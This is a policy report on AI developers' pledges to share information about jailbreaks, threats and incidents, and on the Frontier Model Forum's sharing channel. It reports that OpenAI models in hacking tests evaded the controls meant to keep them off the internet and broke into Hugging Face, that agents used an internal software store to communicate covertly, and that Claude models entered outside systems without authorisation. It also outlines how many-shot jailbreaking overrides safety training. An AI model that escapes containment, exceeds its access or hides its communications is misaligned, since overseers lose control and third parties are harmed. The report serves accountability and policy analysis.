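# AI developers' pledges to share information on threats and incidents, and what came of them

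## What counts as sharing information about AI risks, threats and incidents?

Companies that build large AI models can learn that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, that a certain kind of prompt defeats its safeguards, or that someone has tried to break into it. Outsiders cannot easily find these things out. Since 2023, many leading developers have promised governments that they would share some of this knowledge. The main promises are the White House commitments of July 2023, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, and the commitments the UK and South Korea announced in Seoul in May 2024.

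All of these are government-brokered voluntary commitments. Officials draft or negotiate a text, and companies publicly pledge to follow it, though no statute requires them to. The texts set no penalty for breaking a commitment, but a company that does so may lose goodwill or give legislators a reason to act.

### Who has the information and who could use it

Developers get most of their information about AI risks, threats and incidents from their own work. They test models before release, monitor how customers use them afterwards, and run security teams that watch for intruders. Independent researchers find flaws too, though they depend on the developer to fix them.

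Rival developers are the most obvious recipients because a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, as described in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). News of a dangerous ability can matter to a rival as much as news of a flaw. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a developer may revise its own safety levels after learning what another company's model can do.

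Governments want to know what hostile users could do with a new model. Hospitals, banks and power companies want to know which of their systems an AI-assisted attacker could enter. In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services exchange such findings (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). An organisation already under attack needs the information soonest. Researchers need enough detail to study a failure, and the public needs enough to judge whether a product is safe. A rival developer may need the exact text of a dangerous prompt, but the public is better off not seeing it, at least until the problem is fixed.

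### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can exploit to defeat a model's safety, security or intended function. The most common kind is the *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports a recent jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. "Vulnerability" also has an older meaning, a flaw in ordinary software. The White House group deals with these software flaws, which AI systems are now good at finding.

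A *threat* is an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, or the actor behind the attempt. In one possible case, US officials reportedly suspected in June 2026 that a group linked to China had used a jailbreak of an Anthropic model. The suspicion remains unproven. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) traces the report to unnamed sources of the news site Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the officials had. Defenders recognise a threat by its *indicators*, technical traces such as an internet address or the signature of a malicious file.

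*Misuse* means that an outsider uses a working model to cause harm. This doesn't require breaking into anything. For example, a fraudster can ask a chatbot for a polite business email and send it to a thousand victims. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, including one in August 2024 on a covert Iranian influence operation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) also lists phishing and malware among the tactics these reports describe.

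A *capability of concern* is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, whether or not anyone has tried it. One example is finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, better at this than all but the most skilled human experts.

For *incident* the most careful definition comes from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, draw the line at actual harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

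- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so a *near miss*, which could have caused harm but did not, counts as one.

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was an incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also covers an earlier event, in May, when AI agents used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. The May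 event looks more like a near miss, or at least a precursor. By early July, agents had compromised the same store and caused an outage, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. A reporting rule limited to actual harm would have covered the break-in but not the May event.

### Sharing, reporting, response and disclosure

People in the field often use "information sharing" for any movement of safety information out of a company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to separate the activities involved in a May 2026 brief. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* compares three of them by timing, direction, purpose and actors. Public disclosure has no column in the brief, but it fits the same scheme and appears in the last row below.

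| Activity | Timing | Direction | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many ways | Other developers, researchers, governments | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority | Regulators and oversight bodies | Official awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case | Internal teams and affected parties | Containment and repair |
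| Public disclosure | When the publisher chooses, unless a law sets a date | One way | Everyone, attackers included | Warning, learning and accountability |

A developer can share information before anything has gone wrong, for example by telling a rival or an official about a worrying test result, in the hope of hearing something useful back. Incident reporting starts with an event that meets set criteria and ends with a formal notice to a designated authority. A law or an order usually requires the report, although the Forum acknowledges that a company may also report by choice. A government can receive both shared information, such as an informal briefing about a new model's hacking skills, and incident reports, such as a formal notice that the model has broken into someone's network.

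Incident response is the work of stopping the damage. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. These organisations shared information so they could respond to the incident together, but a company can respond well without telling its competitors anything.

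The Forum's brief represents the industry's view. It recommends narrow definitions of a reportable incident, deadlines that leave time for analysis, and rules that keep participation in a sharing forum from triggering a duty to report. Each would reduce the burden on the Forum's own members. The reasoning is sound, if limited. Regulators notified of every anomaly will struggle to find the serious ones, and companies will share less with each other if every exchange creates a legal obligation. The industry did not invent the distinction between mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also treats mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reporting as separate design questions.

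But the threshold for mandatory reporting determines how much companies share only by choice. The Forum would leave near misses and other precursors largely to voluntary sharing, so under its scheme a company might tell other companies about an event like the one in May 2026 but never tell a regulator.

### The model from cybersecurity

Competitors have long shared computer security information voluntarily. In May 1998 a US presidential directive led the government to ask each critical infrastructure sector, such as banking or telecommunications, to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* describes how the centres collect warnings, analyse them and pass them to their members. According to a government fact sheet from the NSTAC, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications, the centre also "sanitises" the information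 before passing it on, which in practice means removing details that a member would not want others to see. A bank that has been attacked can then warn other banks without revealing embarrassing details about itself.

The Center for Internet Security's *What Is an ISAC?* explains that ISACs are mostly private and that their members govern them. This arrangement helps build trust, but it also means that warnings go to members and outsiders have no general right to see them.

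AI has no settled place in this system. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. In February 2026, an official of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said talks were continuing and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The information technology sector's centre, IT-ISAC, had meanwhile argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. AI was still not among the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors in August 2026, when CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covered a campaign to add it.

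Another computer security institution, the CERT Coordination Center, suits jailbreaks better. Since 1988 the center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has collected reports of software flaws, brought the affected vendors together to fix them, and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for AI models. The important difference from an ISAC is publication, which prevents any vendor from keeping a finding secret permanently.

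### One jailbreak, four paths

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found that a very long prompt, filled with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, could override the safety training of Anthropic's models. They then discovered that the technique, which they called many-shot jailbreaking, also worked on other companies' models.

A developer that patches a flaw silently protects its own customers but not those of its rivals. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that one defence, which screens and alters the prompt before the model receives it, cut the attack's success rate in one case from 61% to 2%. If Anthropic had not published this, other developers would have had to discover both the problem and the remedy themselves. An outsider who tried the same prompt before and after a silent patch might notice that the model had begun to refuse, but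 could not tell whether the company had found a flaw, received a complaint or simply retrained the model.

A developer that finds an exploit can privately warn its rivals. Anthropic did this in 2024 before it published one, and said it wanted a culture in which developers share such exploits openly. It had argued for a regular process of this kind in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. A private warning lets every affected company start on a fix while few attackers know of the flaw, but outsiders can see almost nothing of it. The public evidence for the 2024 briefings is Anthropic's own statement that they took place, in which it named no recipients. Anthropic might not have disclosed even that much if it had not later published the exploit. The Forum now gives its members a standing channel for such warnings, but in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for public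 figures on how much members use it.

An independent researcher who finds the same jailbreak is less free to share it than the developer is. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but they do so under confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave read these agreements as not clearly allowing the finder to warn a second company. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model does allow this.

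A developer can share information by briefing a government. Officials can then test the claim, warn the operators of exposed systems or put pressure on other developers. They can also act in ways that nobody in the industry expected. In June 2026 Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards of Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos that Anthropic had released days earlier. Other companies also called officials. By the next evening the government had placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The controls lasted until 30 June.

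The two sides interpreted the same finding very differently. Anthropic tested the technique and reported that many weaker models, including some from rivals, could find the same software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that a source close to the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The two sides had no shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

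Outsiders learned of Amazon's warning because a popular product became unavailable. Amazon said it does not share the details of such discussions. If the officials had read the report and done nothing, there would probably have been no public sign of the warning.

If the developer publishes the finding, anyone can learn from it, including attackers. In 2024, Anthropic gave three reasons for taking that risk: the attack was simple enough that others would probably find it soon, wider attention would speed up a remedy, and current models did not yet, in its view, pose truly catastrophic risks. The third reason is weaker now that the company sells a model whose hacking skills it restricts to selected partners. A developer can compromise by delaying publication. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a usual wait of 30 days between the release of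 a patch and the publication of full technical details. A jailbreak may need longer, since blocking one version of a prompt does not always block others.

Publication leaves by far the best record. Other researchers can repeat the test, journalists can ask rival companies whether they have fixed the flaw, and public databases can log it. The OECD's monitor did so in *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), which lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies whose models were vulnerable to the attack. The companies would have to disclose when Anthropic warned them and what they did about it.

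## What did the companies promise to share?

Anthropic had already promised the US government that it would "work toward" sharing such information when it privately warned its rivals about many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. It is less clear whether the promise required Anthropic to give the warning. The sharing clauses of 2023 and 2024 are only a few lines long, and a company's obligations under them often depend on a single verb or qualifying phrase.

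The earliest text is the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023. The White House announced eight more signatories that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) and a sixteenth, Apple, in July 2024.

The governments of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. No company signed it, but any organisation could choose to endorse it, including universities and public bodies.

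Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The copy in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists nine that had also made the White House commitments (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and seven that had not (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

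Between them, the three texts contain five clauses on sharing or recording safety information.

| Clause | Verb | Information | Recipient | Timing | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, commitment 2 | "Work toward" sharing; "commit to establish or join" a forum | Trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, attempts to circumvent safeguards | Companies and governments | None set | None |
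| Hiroshima, Action 4 | "Work towards" sharing and reporting; "should" | Incidents, evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to circumvent safeguards | Other developers, industry, governments, civil society, academia, the public | None set | None |
| Hiroshima, Action 2 | "Encouraged to maintain" records | Reported incidents | None named | After deployment | The records themselves |
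| Seoul, list of best practices | "Work toward" sharing | Not specified | Not specified | None set | None |
| Seoul, paragraph VII | "Should still share" | Details of how the company applies its safety framework that it cannot publish | Trusted actors, including home governments | None set | None |

### Would joining a forum be enough?

The heading of Commitment 2 in the White House text commits companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about risks, capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A company can keep this promise without having shared anything yet. The only firm commitment in the paragraph below the heading is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices. Information about risks comes up only in the next sentence, which says more weakly that the forum "can facilitate" its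 exchange.

Suppose a company joins a forum, attends its meetings and helps write guidance on testing, but never tells another member or an official about any jailbreak or worrying test result. Has it kept commitment 2?

There is a good case that a company that set up or joined a forum has kept commitment 2, because that is the only thing the paragraph commits it to do. The phrase "can facilitate" describes what a forum is able to do and doesn't require its members to share anything. Other commitments in the same document are firmer. Under commitment 6, companies "commit to publish reports" on every significant new model release within scope, including the safety evaluations they ran, and anyone can check whether such a report exists. Under commitment 4, they have to offer bounties or prizes to people who report weaknesses, or include AI in their existing bounty programmes. Commitment 2 doesn't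 require them to produce anything comparable for information about risks.

The argument that joining a forum is not enough relies on the heading, which is the commitment itself. The paragraph under it explains how to carry out the commitment, so the forum is a means of sharing information. A company that has useful information and withholds all of it for years is not working toward sharing in any ordinary sense of the words. The heading also includes governments, which a company would leave out if it only joined a forum with other developers.

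The White House described the promise in stronger terms in the fact sheet it issued on the same day, which is preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). There, the companies "commit to sharing information", without the full text's "work toward". The fact sheet also omits dangerous capabilities and lists civil society and academia as recipients, whereas in the full text companies only "engage closely" with them "as appropriate". Because the fact sheet was a summary for the public, the full text should count for more in a dispute over what the companies promised.

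In July 2023, joining a forum was probably enough, because "work toward" allows time to build a channel. That defence is harder to accept three years later, when channels exist. Even so, the stricter reading requires little of a company, because the text sets no amount, level of detail or deadline. Anthropic's briefings on many-shot jailbreaking concerned a single exploit, but they alone might satisfy the promise to share with other companies. Governments promised nothing in return, although "among companies and governments" suggests that information should move in both directions.

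Several of the White House commitments apply only to certain models. In July 2023 they covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which meant more powerful than anything then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so every model the seven companies had already released was left out. Under that definition, a September signatory such as Cohere could have trained its best model yet without the commitments applying, because the model might still be behind OpenAI's. The September version instead compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one, so a signatory's next, stronger model was covered even if rivals had better ones.

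Neither version clearly limits the promise to share, because the restriction applies where a commitment mentions particular models, and commitment 2 mentions none. Commitment 4, by contrast, offers bounties for "systems within scope". A company could argue that commitment 2 is about "frontier AI safety" and advances in "frontier capabilities", and that an old model is relevant to neither. This argument is stronger for capabilities than for jailbreaks, because an attack on an old model may also work on a new one.

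The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations. Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026). A company that considered itself released would therefore probably have to cite a state or foreign law.

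### Incidents in the Hiroshima code

The word "incident" appears in two of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions but not in the White House text. Under Action 4, organisations should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents". The information to be shared includes evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not), and "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards".

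In the OECD's AI principles, on which the code builds, "AI actors" means the people and organisations that take part in developing or running AI systems, not AI agents. A model that gets round its own controls, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, fits better under unintended capabilities.

Action 4 has the widest range of recipients of any clause. Under it, developers should share information with one another, the rest of industry, governments, civil society and academia, and should also report "relevant information to the public". It does not set up incident reporting in the usual sense, because it names no authority to receive the reports, sets no deadline and gives no test of what counts as an incident. The G7 published the code before the OECD had published its definition of an AI incident. Two developers could therefore follow Action 4 in good faith and report different things. One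 might report only a break-in at another company, while the other also reported an agent's strange behaviour in a test.

Action 4 uses the word "appropriate" four times. Organisations are to share information "as appropriate", and to share it with public authorities "as appropriate". This wording has a legitimate use, since developers need room to give different recipients different amounts of detail.

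But each organisation decides for itself whether a disclosure is appropriate, and one that finds every disclosure inappropriate has not clearly broken the code. The best argument against such an organisation is in the code's introduction, which says organisations should follow the actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks". The graver the danger, the harder it is to justify telling nobody. A developer could easily defend keeping quiet about a minor bug, but not about a model's ability to break into hospital computer systems.

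Action 4 ends with the sentence "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." On a narrow reading, the developer should describe the incident but remove source code, training methods and other secrets, much as an ISAC removes details that a member wants to keep from the other members. On a broad reading, the sentence gives the developer a reason not to report at all if it cannot separate the facts from the secrets. This difficulty could arise with evaluation reports, since a detailed one may reveal how a company built an unreleased model.

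The narrow reading fits the words better, because "such reporting" assumes that the developer reports. Even under that reading, the developer decides what to protect, and the recipient may be unable to tell whether the missing details were trade secrets or merely embarrassing.

Action 2 covers what an organisation does internally. It should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and "take appropriate action to address these". This comes closer than anything in commitment 2 to specifying what a company should do with a warning it receives. The wording on records is softer. Organisations are only "encouraged to maintain appropriate documentation of reported incidents", and they do not have to send it to anyone. But a company that keeps no log of incidents has less to share under Action 4, and a later auditor has less to inspect.

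Action 2 also applies only after deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal tests, so a company in the same position could plausibly treat such an event as outside Action 2. It would be harder to exclude the event from Action 4, which covers attempts to get round safeguards "across the AI lifecycle".

Neither action requires an organisation to show that it has shared or recorded anything. The G7 governments promised instead to develop proposals for monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and others, and this work led to a voluntary questionnaire.

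### What Seoul added for home governments

One of the "current best practices" the companies affirmed in Seoul was "to work toward information sharing", but the list doesn't specify what information they would share, with whom, or in what forum. The White House text is the obvious place to look for these details, because the eight items in the Seoul list match the eight White House commitments in the same order and often in nearly the same words. The nine companies that had made both sets of promises were probably restating what they had already agreed to.

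The seven newcomers had made no earlier promise to the White House. Samsung or Zhipu could fairly argue that it had agreed to work toward information sharing in general, and that nobody in Seoul had asked it to accept the American list of topics. By that argument, a company could count exchanging tips on good testing practice as information sharing and would not have to share anything about jailbreaks.

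Paragraph VII has more substance. It belongs to a different part of the Seoul commitments, in which each company promises to publish a safety framework for severe risks. The framework has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company will keep risks below them, and describe what the company will do if it cannot. The company also has to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. Paragraph VII then governs how much of this outsiders get to see, in two steps:

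1. The company should be publicly transparent about how it carries out these promises. It may hold information back if publication would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".
2. The company "should still share" the more detailed information that it cannot publish with "trusted actors", including its home government or a body that government appoints, "as appropriate".

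The word "still" makes this the strongest sharing clause in the three texts. Under the Hiroshima code, a developer can cite intellectual property to limit what it reports to anyone. Under paragraph VII, commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish information, but it is not by itself a reason to withhold it from the government. A company should give trusted actors the information it withholds from the public. "As appropriate" leaves companies some discretion, since a company could argue that a particular official or agency had no need to know.

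The clause also covers only how a company applies its framework, and does not mention incidents. Suppose a test required by the framework shows that a new model is close to the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. That result is a natural candidate for sharing. A criminal's use of the company's chatbot to write fraudulent emails probably is not. An event like the one at OpenAI in May 2026, when agents used an internal software store to communicate, would fall under paragraph VII only if it bore on a threshold or safeguard in the company's own framework. Since each company writes its own framework, it has a good deal of control over what it later has to share.

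A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For most of the original sixteen, this is the United States. For Zhipu it is China, and for G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute it is the United Arab Emirates. The UK announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, but none of the sixteen was based in the UK. A company may treat the British government as a "trusted actor", which the text does not define, but it does not have to. Home governments have no duty to pass on what they learn. If Anthropic told only the US government about a dangerous capability and Zhipu told only the Chinese government, both could argue that they had complied, and neither government would know what the other had been told.

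The only deadline in the Seoul text is for the safety framework, which companies had to publish by the next AI summit, in France. The text sets no date for the sharing in paragraph VII and requires little evidence of it. Under paragraph VIII, a company has to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so.

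### The accord and the declaration of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

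Mascellino recounts that before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to these failures.

Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control:

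- It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It also has to ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

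The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

The companies' accord very likely includes no promise to notify a government, a rival or the public when something goes wrong. The most detailed account, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), goes through the accord layer by layer and mentions no such promise, and neither do the accounts by Mascellino, Basu and Duball.

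Under the accord, a developer must inform its board and outside auditor but need not inform anyone else. If a model broke into another firm's network, its developer could satisfy the accord by finding the cause, fixing it and informing the board committee. Some other law or contract might require the developer to tell the affected firm.

The regular meetings are the closest thing to a channel for sharing incidents. Companies that meet to write standards may well tell each other what has gone wrong, and a standard on containing models would be hard to write otherwise. But as with the 2023 forum, a company can attend and discuss standards without disclosing its incidents. The 2023 text at least listed dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards as subjects for exchange.

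Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg and Amodei each described it as a start, and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to write the measures into law later. The accord does not appear to have cancelled any earlier promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had all made the White House commitments of 2023, which were to last until regulations replaced them, and the accord is a voluntary agreement rather than a regulation. Musk's xAI had not made those commitments but had agreed to the Seoul ones.

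Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration that did mention incidents. It names the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among its foundations. The official English version is the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In one passage, policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". This is firmer than "work toward", but the wording weakens in the details that follow, where the signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing "timely information" on serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other "precursor signals of serious harm".

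The reference to precursors is new and would plausibly cover the May 2026 event at OpenAI. The declaration does not define "AI control incidents", but the drafters presumably had events like the break-in at Hugging Face in mind. The information may pass between companies and governments, between governments, "or between AI companies". Because of the "or", a developer that warned its rivals but never told an official could still claim to have acted in the spirit of the text.

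The signatories also recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is weaker than the promise companies made in 2023, when they committed to establishing or joining such a mechanism. The comparison is a little unfair, since a mechanism that also served governments would be harder to build than an industry forum.

The declaration is firmer about test results. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers also committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Governments promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, who may know of incidents their company has chosen not to share.

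Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the declaration. Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face were among those that signed only the declaration. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord. The United States was not among the nine governments in November.

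## What has passed through the Frontier Model Forum?

On 26 July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They gave it a mandate to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" about AI safety and risks among companies, governments and others. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six had promised the White House that they would establish or join a forum, and the Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate.

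Outsiders know little about what members of the Frontier Model Forum have told one another through it. The evidence is a few short statements by the Forum, its director's testimony to Congress and, for one episode in 2026, press reports based on unnamed sources.

### Twenty months without an agreement

The members did not announce an agreement on sharing until 28 March 2025, 20 months after the launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists ten issue briefs from those 20 months, on subjects such as measuring training compute and testing models for biological risks, and three responses to government consultations. The Forum also helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million.

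In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update that used "information-sharing" to mean telling the public and policymakers about its own work on best practices. The update does not mention a channel between companies, although work on one had probably begun. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the year before March 2025 working with members' experts and lawyers to settle what members would share and what legal protection they needed. Some delay was to be expected, because the Forum had no executive director until October 2023 and competitors have to consider antitrust law before they exchange confidential information.

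Some information passed between members before they had an agreement. The Forum organised what it called "preliminary briefings" on work that members had published, including OpenAI's reports on misuse and several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and it helped notify researchers at the other companies. This weakly supports Anthropic's statement that it briefed its rivals in 2024, since the Forum did not say which jailbreaks it meant and Anthropic helps to fund it. Because the companies published this material anyway, the briefings gave rivals at most a head start and perhaps some extra detail.

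Ten days before announcing the agreement, the Forum published a brief on how to share the results of biological safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the brief's three tiers: results for everyone, results for trusted experts only, and results a company should keep to itself. The agreement created a channel for the middle tier, but only the six members' experts could use it.

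### How the channel works

A company has to be a member of the Forum before it can join the information-sharing agreement. The Forum asks applicants for evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. The agreement is separate from membership. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called it a voluntary "side agreement" in June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). All six members have signed it.

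What a member shares must then fit one of three categories and concern risks particular to the most advanced AI:

| Category | Examples the Forum gives |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, other inputs designed to make a model fail, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; the ability to act autonomously |

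Everyday misuse, such as fraud, doesn't fit the categories well because it targets people rather than the model. But the early briefings covered OpenAI's misuse reports, among other subjects, so the members may interpret the categories broadly.

The agreement has no separate category for incidents. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company could have shared the event as evidence of autonomy, shared the weaknesses in its controls as vulnerabilities, or concluded that the agreement did not cover the event. The Forum has not said publicly whether the other members heard about it through the channel.

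A member that receives information may use it only for purposes on a fixed list. The Frontier Model Forum published the list in May 2026, and it has nine entries:

- detecting threats, which includes compiling profiles of attackers
- making models safer in training, for example with synthetic data that addresses a known gap
- preparing plans for responding to incidents
- designing safety and security tests
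- improving defences against known attacks
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

Suppose Google gives Microsoft a set of working jailbreaks. Microsoft is allowed to try them on its own models, train those models to refuse them and set its monitoring to recognise similar prompts. It is not allowed to use them to advertise the weakness of Google's safeguards, or simply to make its own model more capable. The limit on improving capability is harder to apply to training, since examples that teach a model to recognise malicious code may also teach it something about writing code.

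Nearly all these uses take place inside the receiving company. The list does not include warning a hospital, telling an affected customer or notifying an official. The agreement may cover this elsewhere, perhaps by letting a recipient pass information on if the contributor consents. If it does not, a member that learns of a danger from a rival must let that rival decide whether anyone outside the Forum should know.

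The Forum says only that its "legal and technical architecture" keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. It has not published the agreement or the protocols for using it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Forum's staff see or screen what members send, whether a contributor can stay anonymous as in an ISAC, or whether a member faces consequences for misusing what it receives. They also cannot tell whether members ever have to share anything, though the word "voluntary" suggests they do not.

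### What members have shared, according to the Forum

The December 2025 annual report describes the categories but gives no results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 was the first to describe what members had exchanged. According to the update, members had "successfully shared the covered information", and the examples were security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols".

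A repository of jailbreaks is more useful than a warning about a single jailbreak because the recipient can run the whole collection against a new model, count how many prompts get through, and repeat the test after each change to its safeguards. "Enhanced safety protocols" could mean anything from a detailed filter design to a page of advice. The Forum gave no example of a member reporting a capability of concern to the others, although its wording implies that members had used all three categories.

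The members also used the agreement to develop common resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that both an honest user and an attacker might make, such as a question about how a virus spreads or where a piece of software is weak. The resources include guidance on what a model should answer and datasets for testing whether it follows that guidance. If six companies' models refuse roughly the same requests, someone refused by one model could gain less by asking another. The Forum said in February that it hoped to share more about these resources later in the year, but its list of publications up to the end of July has no document devoted to them.

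In May the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe any of them. Its statements also leave out:

- how many items members have shared
- which members contributed them
- when they did so, and how long after discovering the problem
- what the recipients changed as a result

These facts determine how useful the channel is. Learning of a jailbreak within a day may help a competitor prevent an attack, but a report that arrives six months later may be useful only as a test case. If one company supplies everything, the other five are receiving help without sharing anything themselves. The published statements are consistent with either weekly exchanges among all six members or a few large files and an occasional meeting.

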